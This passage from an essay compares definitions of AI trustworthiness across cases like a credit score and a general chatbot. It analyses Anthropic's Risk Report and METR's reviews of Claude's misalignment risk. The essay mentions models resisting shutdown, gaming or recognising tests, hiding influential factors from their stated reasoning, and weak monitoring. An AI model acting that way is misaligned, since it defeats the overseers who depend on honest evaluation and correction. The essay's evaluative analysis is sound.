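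Two newer laws add to this. The Consumer Credit Directive bans discrimination on further grounds such as age and disability, though lenders may still set different conditions when objective criteria justify them. The AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the postponed rules for such systems apply, a bank will also have to assess a new system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a bank that has looked for bias and documented what it found could satisfy much of the Act and still lose a discrimination case.

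Multi-aspect frameworks usually include fairness, so applying one would at least reveal the problem. The program fails if fairness has a strict minimum, but it may pass if accuracy and explainability can make up for a low fairness score. NIST's item is "fair, with harmful bias managed", and a bank that measured the gap, recorded its reasons and kept the input might claim to have managed the bias. Whoever scores fairness must also choose which kind of equality to measure, because imperfect predictions can't satisfy every measure when groups default at different rates.

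The families of definitions lead to different conclusions about this program because they differ on whose interests count. The bank relies on the score and gets the predictions it paid for. An applicant doesn't choose the score and often can't avoid it. If trustworthiness only means that a program works as specified for those who rely on it, the unequal treatment is a separate moral problem. If it also covers how the people being scored ought to be treated, the program isn't trustworthy, however good its documentation is.

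### A chatbot with no fixed task

EASA suggests that authorities first ask what task a system will support, what the limits of its use are and what it should not be used for. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could answer only the last question precisely, because the same model writes poems, summarises contracts and discusses chest pain. A certifier can't define an error without knowing the use, since an invented court case is fine in a crime novel but a serious failure in a legal brief.

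An airline could make the problem easier by narrowing the task, for example by having a chatbot draft summaries of maintenance records that an engineer then checks line by line. According to EASA's paper, a tool may need no formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. The airline could then rely on the summaries even though nobody had certified the model.

The AI Act also classifies systems as high-risk largely by how they are used. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could ask it to score loan applicants, but a bank that adapts one for that purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that in May the Commission sought comments on draft guidelines for this classification, which include concrete examples.

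Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. They must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer can do all this without establishing that its chatbot gives good medical advice. Whether the chatbot is trustworthy under the EU guidelines therefore depends mostly on their ethical and robust components rather than the legal one, and those components also vary with how the chatbot is used.

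The explanation half of Huang's definition is no easier to meet. Reasoning models often leave out of their stated reasoning factors that are known to have influenced their answers, so investigators can't rely on a model's fluent explanation the way they rely on a flight recorder after an accident.

Lists of aspects can at least produce scores for a chatbot, but the scores change with the prompt, the model version and the tools it can use. A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A high score may also mean less than it seems to. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or taught it to game the tests.

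Cotra thinks much talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. More auditors alone wouldn't solve these problems, just as an aviation authority with unlimited staff couldn't certify an aircraft if nobody had agreed what counted as a dangerous fault.

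### Outsiders judge the evidence about Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its own arguments about risk, and outsiders have begun to test them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long argument, made up of eight main claims, about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic holds, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

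Several lines of evidence support the claim about hidden misalignment, including experience with earlier models, knowledge of how the company trained the new ones, and alignment tests. Their combined strength depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and each of two tests misses half of all misaligned models but never flags an aligned one. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes both has a 2.7% chance of being misaligned. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise tests, the chance is 5.3%, the same as after passing only one. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

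METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

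That verdict is favourable on risk but unfavourable on trustworthiness. A bank that doesn't give a new clerk the vault code runs little risk of the clerk emptying the vault, but it learns nothing about the clerk's honesty and loses its reassurance once the clerk can open the vault. Defining trustworthiness as acceptable risk would not distinguish a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe from one that is able to but wouldn't.

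Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they had no other evidence to draw on. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, whereas an aircraft maker has no such veto over its certifier. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during its checks.

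Other evidence supports the reviewers' caution about safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also highlights an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had at first failed to notice and later disclosed. A checklist that covered only whether such classifiers existed would have missed the gap.

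Anthropic then gave METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published five days before the October review, Anthropic (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. The first results came in November with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

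METR's deeper access did not give the public equally deep evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment much as passengers trust EASA's. But METR has no legal power to keep a model off the market, and its reviews of the July models appeared at least three months after the date they concerned.

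Readers with all the evidence might still reach different verdicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that people's opinions of Anthropic depend on what they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. EASA settles what is sufficient for aircraft by setting requirements in advance. No authority has yet done this for the risk that METR examined.

### What developers mean by "trustworthy"

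Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that describes the character and behaviour the company wants, calls for a model that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have, which may be less than Claude has. Suppose Claude correctly concluded that it should resist being shut down. The people in charge couldn't check its reasoning, so they couldn't tell it apart from a dangerous model that resisted. Anthropic therefore wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident that it knows better.

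This makes trustworthiness depend on evidence as well as good behaviour, so it is closer to the certification half of Huang's definition than to a list of aspects. It also resembles the ISO/IEC requirement that a system meet expectations in a verifiable way. But the constitution goes further than either in describing values such as honesty and care for others, which are close to the goodwill that Baier's followers say machines lack.

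The document also distinguishes between businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. The businesses need to know that Claude will follow their legitimate instructions, while the users need to know that a business can't turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude is supposed to refuse, for example, if a gang asks it to pose as a bank's help desk and collect passwords. The fraudulent chatbot is therefore easier to call untrustworthy under Anthropic's definition than under definitions that take the designer's purpose as given.

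A constitution states what a developer wants but can't show that training has achieved it. METR's October review is better evidence of whether it has, and it found the case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate. By the constitution's own standard, people can't yet rightly place full trust in Claude.

Microsoft uses the word more as the name for a list. In September 2024 it presented "Trustworthy AI" as a set of commitments and product features for security, privacy and safety. Security and privacy were already key aspects in Gates's 2002 memo. A customer can check some of these features one at a time, such as whether a service encrypts its data. This is easier than checking a model's values, but it doesn't show what the model will do when nobody is testing it.

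### The verdicts compared

The definitions differ most on the credit score, because they differ on whose interests count. For the chatbot, the families of definitions differ mainly in whether they give a verdict. Huang and colleagues require good explanations for any of a system's behaviour, which no current chatbot can supply, so no current chatbot meets their definition. The EU guidelines give no verdict until someone specifies a use, and a multi-aspect framework gives scores that a buyer still has to interpret. These differences come from different assumptions about whether one is judging a model, a product or a particular use of it.

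| System | Certification and explanation | EU guidelines | Multi-aspect frameworks | Source of any difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aid with good evidence and trained crews | Accept | Accept, if it is lawful and the ethics assessment finds no serious problem | Accept, if it meets each minimum | Little difference, because the task is narrow and interests largely agree |
| The same aid, secretly recording the crew | Original version accepts; wider version rejects if it covers privacy | Reject as unethical and probably unlawful | Reject if privacy has a minimum | Whether a system must respect interests outside its specification |
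| Accurate, documented credit score that disadvantages women | Original version accepts; wider version rejects if it sets a fairness limit the score fails | Reject as unethical, and as unlawful if the bank can't justify the disadvantage | Low fairness score; rejection depends on minimums and weights | Whether the definition protects the people a system judges or only those who rely on it |
| General-purpose chatbot | Reject, for lack of complete requirements and faithful explanations | No general verdict; depends on the use | A profile of scores that changes with prompts and versions | Whether one judges a model or a particular use of it |
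| Chatbot drafting records that an engineer fully checks | Accept the checked process, but not the chatbot alone | Accept, if the use is lawful and the checking works | Accept, if this use meets each minimum | Whether human checks count as part of the system |
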